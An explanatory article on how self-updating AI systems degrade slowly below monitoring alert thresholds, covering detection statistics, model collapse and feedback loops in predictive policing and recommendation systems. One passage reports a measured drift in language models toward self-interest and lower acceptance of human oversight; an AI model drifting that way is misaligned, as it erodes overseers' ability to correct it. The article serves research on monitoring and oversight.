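# Slow degradation below alert thresholds in self-updating AI systems

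## What it means to degrade below an alert threshold

A *self-updating system* is an AI system whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts), memory, tools or training data change during use, partly as a result of its own output or decisions. For example, a shop's recommendation engine might retrain on the clicks its own suggestions drew, and a software agent (a language model that carries out tasks with tools) might keep notes on finished jobs and consult them before the next one.

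*Degradation* is a lasting loss in a quality that matters, such as accuracy, diversity, fairness or safe behaviour. People tend to notice when one update causes a large loss. They are less likely to notice when a system loses a little with each update for months, because each loss is too small to trigger an alert.

Most monitoring relies on an *alert threshold*, the value of a monitored quantity at which people receive a notification. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, write the usual rule as an inequality. An alert goes out when

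current score < reference score − margin.

The *reference* is whatever the operators compare current performance with, such as the score on a validation set from before release. It can be fixed, or it can be rolling, which means it moves with recent data or the latest version. There is little guidance on how to choose either the reference or the margin. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US government report based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists the setting of baselines and thresholds as an open gap.

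### A loss of 0.2 points a week

Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of the tasks its users bring. Each week its operators draw 500 fresh tasks and count the successes. Even if the system never changes, the count will not come out at 450 every time. Some weeks' draws contain more hard tasks, and a language model can answer the same question differently on two tries. The *standard error* is the typical size of this wobble. For a success rate p measured on n tasks it is

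√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/500) ≈ 0.0134,

or 1.34 percentage points. About two weeks in three, the score of an unchanged system lands within 1.34 points of 90%, and about nineteen weeks in twenty it lands within twice that distance.

Suppose the system now loses 0.2 points a week. The obvious check, comparing this week's score with last week's, would miss the decline. The noise in the difference between two independent scores is √2 times the noise in one, or 1.90 points here, and the real weekly change is about a tenth of that. Ignoring ties, the score falls in roughly 54 weeks out of 100 and rises in the other 46, which nobody looking at a dashboard could tell from a coin toss. After 52 weeks the system has lost 10.4 points. It now succeeds on just under 80% of tasks, and its failure rate has doubled.

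Adding test tasks improves detection only slowly. The operators would need about 173,000 tasks a week for a single week's loss to reach the usual 95% limit for statistical significance.

Asking the same questions every time makes smaller differences detectable without adding questions to the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a coding test of 164 questions on which a model scores 50%. Two models given different questions must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant, but 2 to 4 points is enough if both answer the same questions and the tester averages over repeated answers. Across the paper's examples, these two measures together cut noise by a factor of three to six. Even a sixfold cut would leave about 0.3 points of noise in the weekly comparison, more than the weekly loss. A system that learns during use may also learn the repeated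 questions, unless the operators keep them out of its training data as an *anchor set*, a frozen collection of test cases for comparing all versions.

Noise like this also affects other tests. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing test results, warns that a 2-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends first testing an unchanged model against itself to measure how much apparent change is noise, and then, whenever a test finds no change, stating how large a change it could have missed. By that standard, "no significant change since last week" is a weak statement in the 500-task example, because the score could still have dropped by more than three points.

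### Where to put the floor

The operators might replace weekly comparisons with a fixed floor, alerting whenever the score falls below 85%, which is 5 points under the 90% reference. The system's true success rate reaches this floor in week 25, but the first alert will probably come sooner, because a single reading that is low by chance can trigger it. By week 18, when the true rate has fallen 3.6 points, the chance of at least one reading below 85% is slightly better than even. The operators may not be convinced by the alert, though, because the next week's reading has about a four in five chance of being back at or above the floor.

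The time between the start of a change and the alert is the *detection delay*. Eighteen weeks is a long delay. Raising the floor would shorten it but cause more *false alarms*, which are alerts that go out when nothing has changed. The usual measure is the *average run length* (ARL), the average number of checks before an alert. When nothing has changed, the ARL is the average time to a false alarm. The table shows the detection delay and the average time to a false alarm for the 500-task test.

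| Floor | True rate reaches the floor | First alert more likely than not by | Average time to a false alarm if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | week 25 | week 18 | about 110 years |
| 86% | week 20 | week 14 | about 11 years |
| 87% | week 15 | week 9 | about 18 months |
| 88% | week 10 | week 5 | about 16 weeks |
| 89% | week 5 | week 3 | about 5 weeks |

An early alert from a floor of 88% is only weak evidence that a system is declining. In the first five weeks, a declining system has a slightly better than even chance of triggering an alert, but a healthy one still has a 27% chance. Few operators watch only one measure, and more measures produce more false alarms. With fifty independent measures of this kind, each with its floor at 88%, a healthy system would produce about three false alarms every week.

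Better statistical methods reduce the tradeoff between fast detection and false alarms but don't eliminate it. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) simulates a stream of readings whose average shifts at reading 500 by a tenth of their spread, too little to see by eye. CUSUM, a method that keeps a running sum of the evidence for a shift, detects it 60 readings later when the alarm limit is 2. A limit of 1 would detect the shift sooner but would also have caused a false alarm at reading 112.

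The sensitivity of a live monitor often depends on how many alerts its reviewers can handle. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at a large US retailer in which a language model scores product recommendations. On a benchmark labelled by human reviewers, one set of scoring instructions caught 75% of the bad recommendations and another caught 58%. The team deployed the second set, partly because it reduced the alerts to a number the reviewers could handle.

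### Gradual and abrupt change

*Gradual drift* is a change spread over many steps, each small compared with the noise in the measurement. Whether a change is gradual therefore depends on the measurement as well as the system. A loss of 0.2 points a week is gradual when measured on 500 tasks, but much less so on 173,000. If the same system had lost all 10.4 points in one week, that week's test score would almost certainly have fallen below the 85% floor and triggered an alert.

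*From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) separates sudden drift in data streams from two slow kinds. In one, a new pattern replaces an old one over time, and in the other, the pattern changes continuously. The two slow kinds look much the same in a weekly average, so "gradual" covers both here. The paper also reports a proposal that a change must persist for more than one time step to count as drift, which is meant to exclude passing disturbances.

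Some experiments suggest that a detector can miss a change simply because it is slow. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) corrupted the sensor readings of simulated walking robots by an amount that grew at a constant rate within each run. Hong tested 16 rates and ran several detectors on the errors of a model that predicted each robot's next state. The detectors almost never fired below a certain rate of drift and almost always fired slightly above it. Changing the settings of one detector alone shifted this critical rate by roughly a factor of ten. However, each run ended 700 steps after the drift began, so a longer run might have detected some of the drifts that were missed. The finding is therefore best read as evidence that a slow enough drift can go undetected until monitoring ends. At moderate rates of drift, one fragile robot fell over before any detector fired.

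### Change from outside and change from within

A system's score can fall because the world changed independently of it, which researchers call *exogenous* change, or because the system itself caused the change, which they call *endogenous*. The score alone is not enough to tell which happened. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives hospital examples of each. An ageing population changes a hospital's mix of patients, whatever the model does. A model that predicts readmissions can prompt follow-up care that keeps high-risk patients out of hospital. The new records then show these patients doing well, and a model that retrains on them learns to rate similar patients as low-risk.

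Usually both happen at once. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data that a system meets at time t as a mixture:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t.

Here θ stands for the system's current weights, D(θ) for the data that arise in response to the system, and P_t for data that change independently of it. The share of data that comes from P_t is α_t, which ranges from 0, where all the data depend on what the system does, to 1, where none do.

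The difference matters for repair because retraining on recent data, the standard response to outside change, can also introduce self-caused damage. To tell the two apart, operators can keep a frozen copy of the original system and run it on each week's tasks. If the live system declines and the copy does not, the updates did the damage. If both decline together, the tasks have become harder, though the live system may have contributed to that.

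Degradation is harder to trace in systems with several changing parts. In *Mining the Self-Rewriting System*, Darbari, Salavati and colleagues (2026) sketch a telecom agent that applies a repair guide, which changes the network's measurements. Another component trains on those measurements, and its explanations are added to the library that supplies the agent's next guide. They distinguish this drift across components from *model collapse*, the loss of diversity and accuracy in a generative model trained repeatedly on model-generated data.

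### Hard cases

The definition of degradation contains two judgements, "lasting" and "a quality that matters", and some cases put pressure on them.

A loss that levels off still counts as degradation, because the definition requires only that the loss be lasting. Suppose the 500-task system loses two points over ten weeks and then stays at 88% permanently. This is hard to catch because a floor of 85% produces an alert only about once a year, and each time the following week's reading looks fine. A dip to 88% that reversed within two weeks would not count as degradation. Telling the two apart requires an average over many weeks, because any single reading is too noisy to show whether the true rate has recovered.

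Gains on some tasks can completely hide losses on others. Suppose half the 500 tasks are billing questions and half are technical ones, and each week the success rate rises by 0.4 points on billing questions and falls by 0.4 points on technical ones. After twenty weeks the rates are 98% and 82%, and the overall score is still 90%. The system has become worse for anyone with a technical question, and this counts as degradation if technical help matters in its own right. The operators have to decide in advance whether it does, because afterwards it is easy to find some average that held steady.

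Real measurements show the same pattern. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested models for drift on seven dimensions of behaviour and found clear shifts in two, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, while the overall score did not change. Guan and colleagues cite a nine-year study of models that predict kidney injury. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates. Measuring each quality separately is less precise, however. With 250 tasks for each type of question, the standard error rises from 1.34 to 1.90 points.

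A loss that the people responsible for a system foresaw, measured and accepted is a change in what they want from it, not degradation, even if the decision proves to be a mistake. The sensible response is to set a new reference. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding tool Claude Code to cut long waits. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence for much less delay on most tasks. Users disliked the result, and Anthropic concluded that the change was a mistake and reversed it in April.

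The same post describes a contrasting case, in which nobody had agreed to accept the loss. An instruction to keep answers short passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests, run after complaints, showed a 3% drop on one of them. If the instruction had stayed in place, the loss would have counted as degradation.

Developers made both of those changes by hand. A self-updating system can make the same kind of trade-off without anyone deciding to. For example, it may learn from user ratings that people like quick answers, and become less careful as a result. That counts as degradation even if the average user is happier, as long as carefulness matters and nobody with the authority to sacrifice it has chosen to.

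## How training on its own output degrades a model

Model collapse can happen even if the outside world stays the same. It arises in a *feedback loop*, in which a system's output or decisions shape the data it later learns from. A model generates text or images, called *synthetic data*. The next version trains on them and then generates the training data for the version after it. Each round is called a *generation*.

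*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) traces the damage to three sources of error. A finite sample of a model's output will by chance leave out some of what the model could have produced. The next model may also be too simple to match its data, as when fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks. And training may miss the best available fit even when data are unlimited. Each error may be small in one generation. But when a model is trained only on its predecessor's output, nothing in the data distinguishes the errors from the facts, so the model learns the errors and adds its own.

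Models usually lose rare material first. Suppose each document a model writes has a one in a thousand chance of mentioning a certain disease, and the model writes 1,000 documents for its successor to train on. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If so, the successor can't learn about the disease from them, and neither can later generations that train only on synthetic data.

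Shumailov and colleagues use the term *early collapse* for the stage when a model loses information about the tails of the distribution, meaning its rare cases. In *late collapse*, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less. Early collapse is harder to notice because an average score may hardly change when rare cases disappear.

### A worked example

The simplest case is a model that consists of a single bell curve. Suppose the real data have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each generation draws n = 100 values from the current curve, fits a new curve to them and throws them away. It fits by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those 100 values most probable. The new variance (the square of the standard deviation) is then

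σ̂² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

This formula measures distances from the sample's own average, x̄, which fits the sample slightly better than the true mean does. The estimate therefore comes out a little low, by a factor of 1 − 1/n on average. With 100 samples the expected variance falls by 1% a generation:

E[σ_t²] = 0.99^t.

The variance of the model's output halves in about 69 generations. Nobody could see this decline by comparing one generation with the next, because chance alone moves the variance up or down by around 14% each time.

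The tails shrink much faster than the variance. Based on the expected variance, the standard deviation is down 10% after 21 generations. If the mean stays at 0, the share of values more than three original standard deviations away has fallen from 0.27% to 0.09% by then, a loss of about two thirds. The share within one original standard deviation has risen only from 68% to 73%. By the time the variance has halved, more than 99% of those extreme values are gone.

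In any one run, the mean drifts away from 0, although its expected value stays there, because the average of 100 draws is never exactly right and the errors add up. After 21 generations it is typically 0.44 original standard deviations from where it started. A run that has drifted upwards by that much has lost 95% of the values below −3, while values above +3 have become about 60% more common. A real chain of models may therefore lose one kind of rare case and produce too much of another.

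Averaging over many runs hides this degradation. If someone pooled the output of thousands of separate chains, the pooled variance would still be 1, because the scatter of the chains' means exactly offsets the narrowing of their individual curves. The 69-generation figure also understates how quickly a typical run degrades, because a few runs with unusually high variance raise the average. The median run halves its variance in about 34 generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse on a single run, because a developer of large language models can afford only one.

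Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the 1% average loss but does not prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability one if the sample size stays fixed. This happens because the changes multiply, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the original.

Larger samples slow collapse. The halving time grows in proportion to n, so increasing n to 10,000 would lengthen it from 69 generations to about 6,900. If finite sampling were the only problem, collapse would mainly threaten systems that retrain on small batches of their own output.

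### Experiments with language models

Shumailov and colleagues also ran the best-known experiment on real text. They fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125M, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, or word pieces, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next generation on the continuations. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to real text. When they kept none of the original data, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation, performance degraded only slightly.

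Later generations produced more of the text to which the original model assigned a high probability, which narrowed the output. They also introduced new errors, producing some text that the original model would never have produced. Part of the narrowing probably came from the team's use of beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations and so favours common phrasing even without sampling error.

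Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, ran the same small model through 50 generations on software documentation. In each generation, the model wrote continuations of 1,000 real passages, and the next generation trained only on those continuations. In one loop, every generation started from the original weights, while in the other, each started from the previous generation's weights, as many self-updating systems would.

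To measure diversity, the team had every generation answer the same fixed set of prompts and converted each answer into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. Their score is the logarithm of a determinant, which reflects the volume the answers fill in that 384-dimensional space. It fell by 151 in the restart loop and by 1,537 in the weight-inheriting loop. If those drops were spread evenly over the 384 dimensions, the variance in each dimension would have fallen by about a third in the restart loop and by 98% in the weight-inheriting loop.

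The comparison does not isolate the effect of synthetic data. By generation 50, the weight-inheriting model had made 250 passes through its training text, while the restarted model had made only five. Fifty rounds on the *real* passages might also have narrowed the weight-inheriting model, and the reported runs include no such control. Some of the loss could be catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) treats forgetting as a separate problem from model collapse, because it comes from interference between tasks rather than from a model training on its own output. The two problems also need different fixes, since cleaner data would not cure forgetting.

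### Checking synthetic data before training on it

An obvious remedy is to discard bad output before the next generation trains on it. Code is good for testing this because a computer can check some of its properties. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four code-writing models on their own programs for five rounds, with 5,000 programs selected per round. Some runs had no review. Others used a fixed external check, such as whether the program compiles or is long enough and not too repetitive. In the rest, the model scored its own programs and kept the top quarter.

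The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt in HumanEval+, a standard set of programming exercises. For each kind of review, it shows the version that scored highest.

| Model | Before the loop | No review | External check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
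| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model ended far below its starting point, regardless of review. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training requires external verification, but these scores support that only weakly, since self-review came out ahead for three of the four models. On MBPP+, another set of exercises, StarCoder2 and Code Llama scored higher with no review than with either kind. The comparison also gave self-review an advantage, because it chose 5,000 programs from 20,000 candidates, while the compile check on the Qwen model needed only 5,568 candidates to fill its quota in the last round.

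Their better argument is about what self-review turns into. Let p(c|x) be the probability that the model writes program c for task x, and r(x,c) the probability that the reviewer accepts it. The next generation then trains on

q(c|x) = p(c|x) r(x,c) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the overall acceptance rate for the task. If the reviewer rates everything the model tends to write as equally good, r is the same for every c. It cancels against Z, which leaves q = p, exactly as if there had been no review. A model that reviews itself may drift towards this point, because its idea of good code changes along with the code it writes.

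The experiment shows signs of this. One form of self-review gave programs rising scores while the model's results on the exercises fell. In the last round for Qwen, 32.0% of the programs that passed self-review would run, compared with 33.4% of unreviewed programs and 89.8% of those that passed the compile check. But an external check protects only the property it tests, and a program can run and still do the wrong thing. This is probably why the compile check did not stop the model from degrading either.

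Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, propose a filter that learns from samples labelled good or bad in the first rounds. They treat the model's parameters as drifting from the true values in a random walk, and they train the filter to select data that move the parameters back, with a stronger correction the further they have drifted. They prove that this prevents collapse without ever-larger samples, as long as the filter achieves the required correction. Their experiments start from normally distributed data, which is very different from text, and the method relies on the early labels being right. Like the compile check, the filter works by adding information that the model's own output does not contain.

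### What changes if the original data stay

All of the loops so far replaced most or all of the training data at each generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that real datasets accumulate. Each new model's output is added to the human text and the output of earlier models, and the next model can train on all of it.

They compare the alternatives mathematically in linear regression, where each model learns to predict a number from d inputs using T examples per generation. The first model's expected error is

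c = σ²d / (T − d − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the data. If each generation trains only on its predecessor's output, fresh noise adds another c every time, so the error after n generations is nc. If the data accumulate, generation i's batch makes up only 1/i of the dataset when it arrives. Because the error is squared, that batch adds c/i², and the total is

c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < cπ²/6 ≈ 1.64c.

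The larger size of accumulated datasets does not fully explain the difference. The paper also considers a third case, in which the dataset grows at the same rate but the latest model generates all the data. The error then grows as c(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which is slow but has no limit.

| Data used at each generation | Error after 10 generations | Error after 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic data, fixed size | 10c | 100c | none |
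| Latest synthetic data, growing size | 2.9c | 5.2c | none |
| All data so far, real and synthetic | 1.55c | 1.63c | 1.64c |

Keeping the original data therefore makes a qualitative difference, but synthetic data can still degrade the model, with the error settling at up to 64% above the first model's.

The same pattern appeared in small language models trained from scratch on simple children's stories. A GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters began with a loss of 1.82 on held-out stories, where lower is better. By the fourth round, the loss had risen to 2.39 with replacement, and to 2.18 with replacement by a growing synthetic dataset. With accumulation, it fell to 1.74. Replacement did the most damage when the models generated text at a low temperature, which favours probable words. By round ten, the loss was 9.85 at the low temperature and 2.91 at the normal one.

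The improvement under accumulation probably comes from longer training rather than from the synthetic stories. Each model made one pass through its data, so a larger dataset meant more training steps. On a fifth of the stories, four rounds of accumulation cut the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, but three passes through the original stories cut it to 1.99.

Accumulation also did not fully protect rare features. In an experiment with photographs of faces, the error rose with each round even though the loop kept all its real data, but it rose much more slowly than with replacement. The model showed early collapse, in that the generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender but largely lost glasses and accessories.

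### Why the results disagree

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that much of the disagreement about model collapse comes from differing definitions. They found eight in 28 papers. Under some, collapse means any rise in average error, a catastrophic rise or a rise without limit. Under others, it means lost diversity, vanishing rare cases, merged categories, invented material or a smaller benefit from additional data. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same graph and said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising.

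The paper's second objection is that the most alarming results depend on unrealistic conditions. Developers of the largest models train on growing collections of increasingly well-filtered data and already hold large stores of text from before generative AI. The paper reports that no major model up to early 2025 is known to have come from a chain in which each model continued training from its predecessor's weights.

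In the simplest mathematical model, each generation copies the frequencies in a finite sample, and the expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the data, a measure of their variety. By this estimate, with roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the degradation.

These are good reasons to doubt that synthetic text on the web will ruin the next large model, but they are less reassuring about a system that updates itself every week. It may well continue training from its own weights, and it may learn from a few thousand recent examples without reusing its original training data. The reassuring results apply only if its operators keep the original data in the training mix.

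The accumulation results also don't settle what happens to rare cases. The proofs put a limit on average error, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had connected the other definitions of model collapse to assumptions about how data build up. They predict that average performance will not collapse but that some rare material will be lost, though how much and how quickly is unclear.

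How much real data a loop needs is also unsettled, partly because "enough" depends on the definition. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a result known as strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Such a model could still avoid getting worse from one generation to the next, so the result is compatible with the minor loss that Shumailov and colleagues saw when they kept only 10% of the original data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that sufficient human data can prevent collapse but small fixed shares of real data appear insufficient, and it treats the required amount as an open question.

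### Early signs

Xie and Hu list several signs that operators could watch for. The model gives higher probability to the most likely next words, its output contains fewer distinct phrases, and its accuracy on rare cases drops early. Few studies have directly tested how well such signs work, and those studies are small.

In *SIGMA*'s weight-inheriting loop, the volume score began to fall almost at once, while a measure of repeated phrases rose more gradually. Gu and colleagues also computed a more cautious score, which bounds the volume by assuming the worst about answers outside the sample. This score fell by 142 in the restart loop but by only 2.4 in the weight-inheriting loop, even though the main score fell about ten times as far there. A team that watched only the cautious score would have missed the worse collapse. The experiment compares curves without setting an alert threshold, so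 it gives no false-alarm rate.

Another approach is to inspect the data before training. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) combines three measures of a text collection: the variety of its vocabulary, how sharply its rare phrases thin out, and how much its predictability varies across three small language models. This variation tends to be smaller for generated text. The combined score measures how much a collection differs from a reference sample of human writing.

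The score ranked a generated document above a human one between 81% and 97% of the time, depending on which model wrote the generated one. Each test used only 12 generated and 12 human documents, and repeated runs differed by 5 to 15 points. When the researchers added crude, repetitive templates to clean text, vocabulary alone tracked the amount of contamination better than the combined score did. The rare-phrase measure was the weakest of the three. The researchers expect the order to change with fluent text, which keeps a wide vocabulary while losing rare phrases, but have not shown this.

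Their clearest result is that the false alarm rate depends on which documents are used to set the threshold. They aimed for a rate of 5%, but when they set the threshold from the same 15 documents that defined normal text, the detector flagged 21% of clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical samples. Setting it from a separate pool of 100 documents brought the rate down to between 4% and 7% across all six kinds of text. None of the synthetic text came from a recursive loop, so the tests show some ability to recognise generated text, but not whether the score rises as a model goes through more generations of collapse.

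### Evidence from deployed models

None of these studies documents model collapse in a deployed model, but the conditions for it exist. Song and colleagues point out that AI-written code is entering the repositories that supply training data, and that AI systems now review some of it. Schaeffer and colleagues describe loss of diversity as a current problem, but a model can lose diversity for reasons other than training on its own output.

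Public evidence of collapse would be hard to obtain even if it were under way. Developers change the data, model size and training method between releases, so a later model may be better on average but have lost rare knowledge that its predecessor had. To attribute that loss to synthetic data, a developer would need to train two otherwise identical models, one with synthetic data and one without, and compare them on an anchor set with enough rare cases to show a difference.

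## How a system's decisions distort the data it learns from

A system can distort its training data without generating any of it, because its decisions about where to look, whom to accept or what to show also determine which facts enter its records. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. If the system retrains on those records, its old decisions influence its new ones, even if every record is accurate.

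Researchers have studied this distortion most closely in *predictive policing*, which uses software and past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Residents report some of the crimes that are added to the records, and officers on patrol discover others. Which crimes the officers discover depends on where the software sent them.

### Patrols as draws from an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop as an urn of coloured balls. A precinct has one officer and two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the software's estimate of A's share of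 crime and the chance that the next patrol goes to A. The goal is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate, and that a share x of the n balls is red. The next ball to go in will be red with probability x, because the officer visits A with probability x and is equally likely to find a crime in either place. The expected share of red balls after that addition is

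(xn + x)/(n + 1) = x.

On average, the share stays where it is, and nothing pulls it towards the correct value of one half. Random draws move it up or down, but each new ball matters less as the urn fills, so the share eventually settles. The final value is random, with odds that depend on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one area will permanently get more than 90% of the patrols. With 80 red balls and 20 black ones, A will get 80% of patrols on average, although the two areas are identical. An officer who chose between the areas by tossing a coin would learn the true rates.

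Now suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. B's fair share of patrols is 11/21, or 52.4%. But each of B's black balls now leads to new black balls at a rate 10% higher than each of A's red balls leads to new red ones, and this advantage compounds. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share goes to 100% with probability one, whatever the urn held at the start.

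The proof does not establish how long this takes, which depends heavily on what happens to old records. The basic urn keeps them all. If it starts with 100 balls of each colour and the officer makes one patrol a day, B's share will typically be about 52.5% after ten years and 57% after a century. Reaching 90% would take longer than the universe has existed. On any realistic timescale, the bias in the starting records matters much more than the runaway feedback.

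The outcome is very different when a system discards old records. Suppose a department with many officers divides each month's patrols according to the previous month's discoveries alone. The odds in favour of B then grow by 10% every month. Starting from an even split, B gets 52.4% of patrols after one month, 76% after a year and 90% after 23 months, although its share never rises by more than 2.4 points in a month. Model collapse showed the same contrast between replacing data and accumulating them. Real systems often fall between the two extremes. For example, Ensign and colleagues trained PredPol, a commercial policing program, on the most recent 180 days of records in their simulations.

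### Adding crimes that residents report

Reports from residents can weaken the loop because they come in from both areas, wherever the officer goes. Let w be the weight that the software gives to reports and 1 − w the weight it gives to discoveries. If a share x of patrols goes to A, and λ_A and λ_B are the two crime rates, the expected additions to the records each day are

A: (1 − w)xλ_A + wλ_A

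B: (1 − w)(1 − x)λ_B + wλ_B.

The split settles when A's share of these additions equals x. The table shows B's long-run share of patrols.

| Weight on reported crime | Crime rates of 10% and 11% | Crime rates of 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 62.4% | 91.1% |
| 50% | 53.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% (the fair share) | 52.4% | 66.7% |

Giving reports even a small weight prevents the complete runaway, but some distortion remains as long as discoveries have any weight. The distortion is larger when the areas differ more, which is also when sending patrols to the right place matters most. These figures assume that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. If people in one area trust the police less and report fewer crimes, the reports also add bias.

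### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction. When the officer discovers a crime, they draw a second ball and add the new record only if that ball differs in colour from the first. The chance of adding a red ball on a given day is then x × λ_A × (1 − x), and the chance of adding a black one is (1 − x) × λ_B × x. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so it cancels and new records arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, however the patrols are divided.

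For example, if 90% of patrols go to A, the rule discards 90% of the discoveries in A and 10% of those in B. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample. Reports don't need this filter because they don't depend on the patrols.

The researchers tested the filter on PredPol with crime data from Oakland, California. Over 300 simulated years, the ordinary program's patrol shares varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right level. With the filter, they fluctuated noisily around the correct share. The filter changes only the program's input, so a police department could use it without access to the program's code.

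The correction discards a larger share of discoveries as patrols become more lopsided. With equal crime rates, it keeps half of all discoveries when patrols are evenly split, 18% when the split is 90 to 10, and 2% when it is 99 to 1. It can't recover anything about an area that gets no patrols. It also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate. If they stop people more readily in one neighbourhood, the filtered records will preserve that bias.

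### Evidence from Oakland and Los Angeles

The Oakland data came from Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), the best-known simulation study of predictive policing. They compared police records of drug crime with an estimate of actual drug use, built from a national health survey and a synthetic population matching the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the rest of the city.

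They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was similar. This part of the study shows an algorithm reproducing a bias already in the records, with no feedback involved.

To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the program sent them, and they added those crimes to the next day's data. The predicted crime rate in targeted places then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. The simulation shows what would follow from the 20% assumption but provides no evidence that the assumption is right. The Markup (2021), a news outlet, points out that the study also didn't use any predictions that PredPol had made for a police force.

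The main field evidence comes from a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of twenty small target areas, made by either an algorithm or a human crime analyst. The choice was random, and the officers did not know which had made the map. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days. In the Southwest division, for example, Black people made up 66% of arrests on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days.

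Police made roughly twice as many arrests inside the target areas on algorithm days as on analyst days (208 versus 102 in Southwest). But the algorithm's areas also had about twice as much reported crime, and the number of arrests per crime was similar or lower. The ethnic comparison inside these areas is less precise because the numbers are small. In Southwest's target areas, the Black share of arrests was 70% on analyst days and 76% on algorithm days, a difference that chance could easily produce.

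The trial is good evidence that switching from analysts to this algorithm did not immediately change who got arrested, but it provides little evidence about feedback. The algorithm and the analysts took turns in the same divisions, so a bias that built up in the shared crime records could have affected both algorithm days and analyst days. The comparison also can't show whether arrests were biased to begin with. And the trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report, so its data depended much less on patrols than drug records do. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for arrests or for crimes that police have discretion to pursue. The Markup adds that PredPol's founders carried out the analysis.

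The two studies are therefore compatible. The Oakland study shows how a loop could amplify bias when the records depend on police activity, and the Los Angeles study found no added bias in the short run when the records mostly did not depend on it. To observe a slow loop directly, a city would have to let separate models learn from separate districts long enough to see whether the patrols they direct drift away from an independent measure of crime.

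### What a click reveals

People can click only on the items a recommendation system shows them, and their clicks depend on how prominently the system displays an item as well as how much they want it. If the system treats every click as a sign of preference, it overestimates how much people want the items it displays most prominently.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulate this with 100 users whose tastes never change. At each step, a user chooses the item with the highest value of

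n^(−0.8) × P,

where P is how much the user expects to like the item and n is its position in the list. An item in tenth place has to look more than six times as appealing as the first one to win the click.

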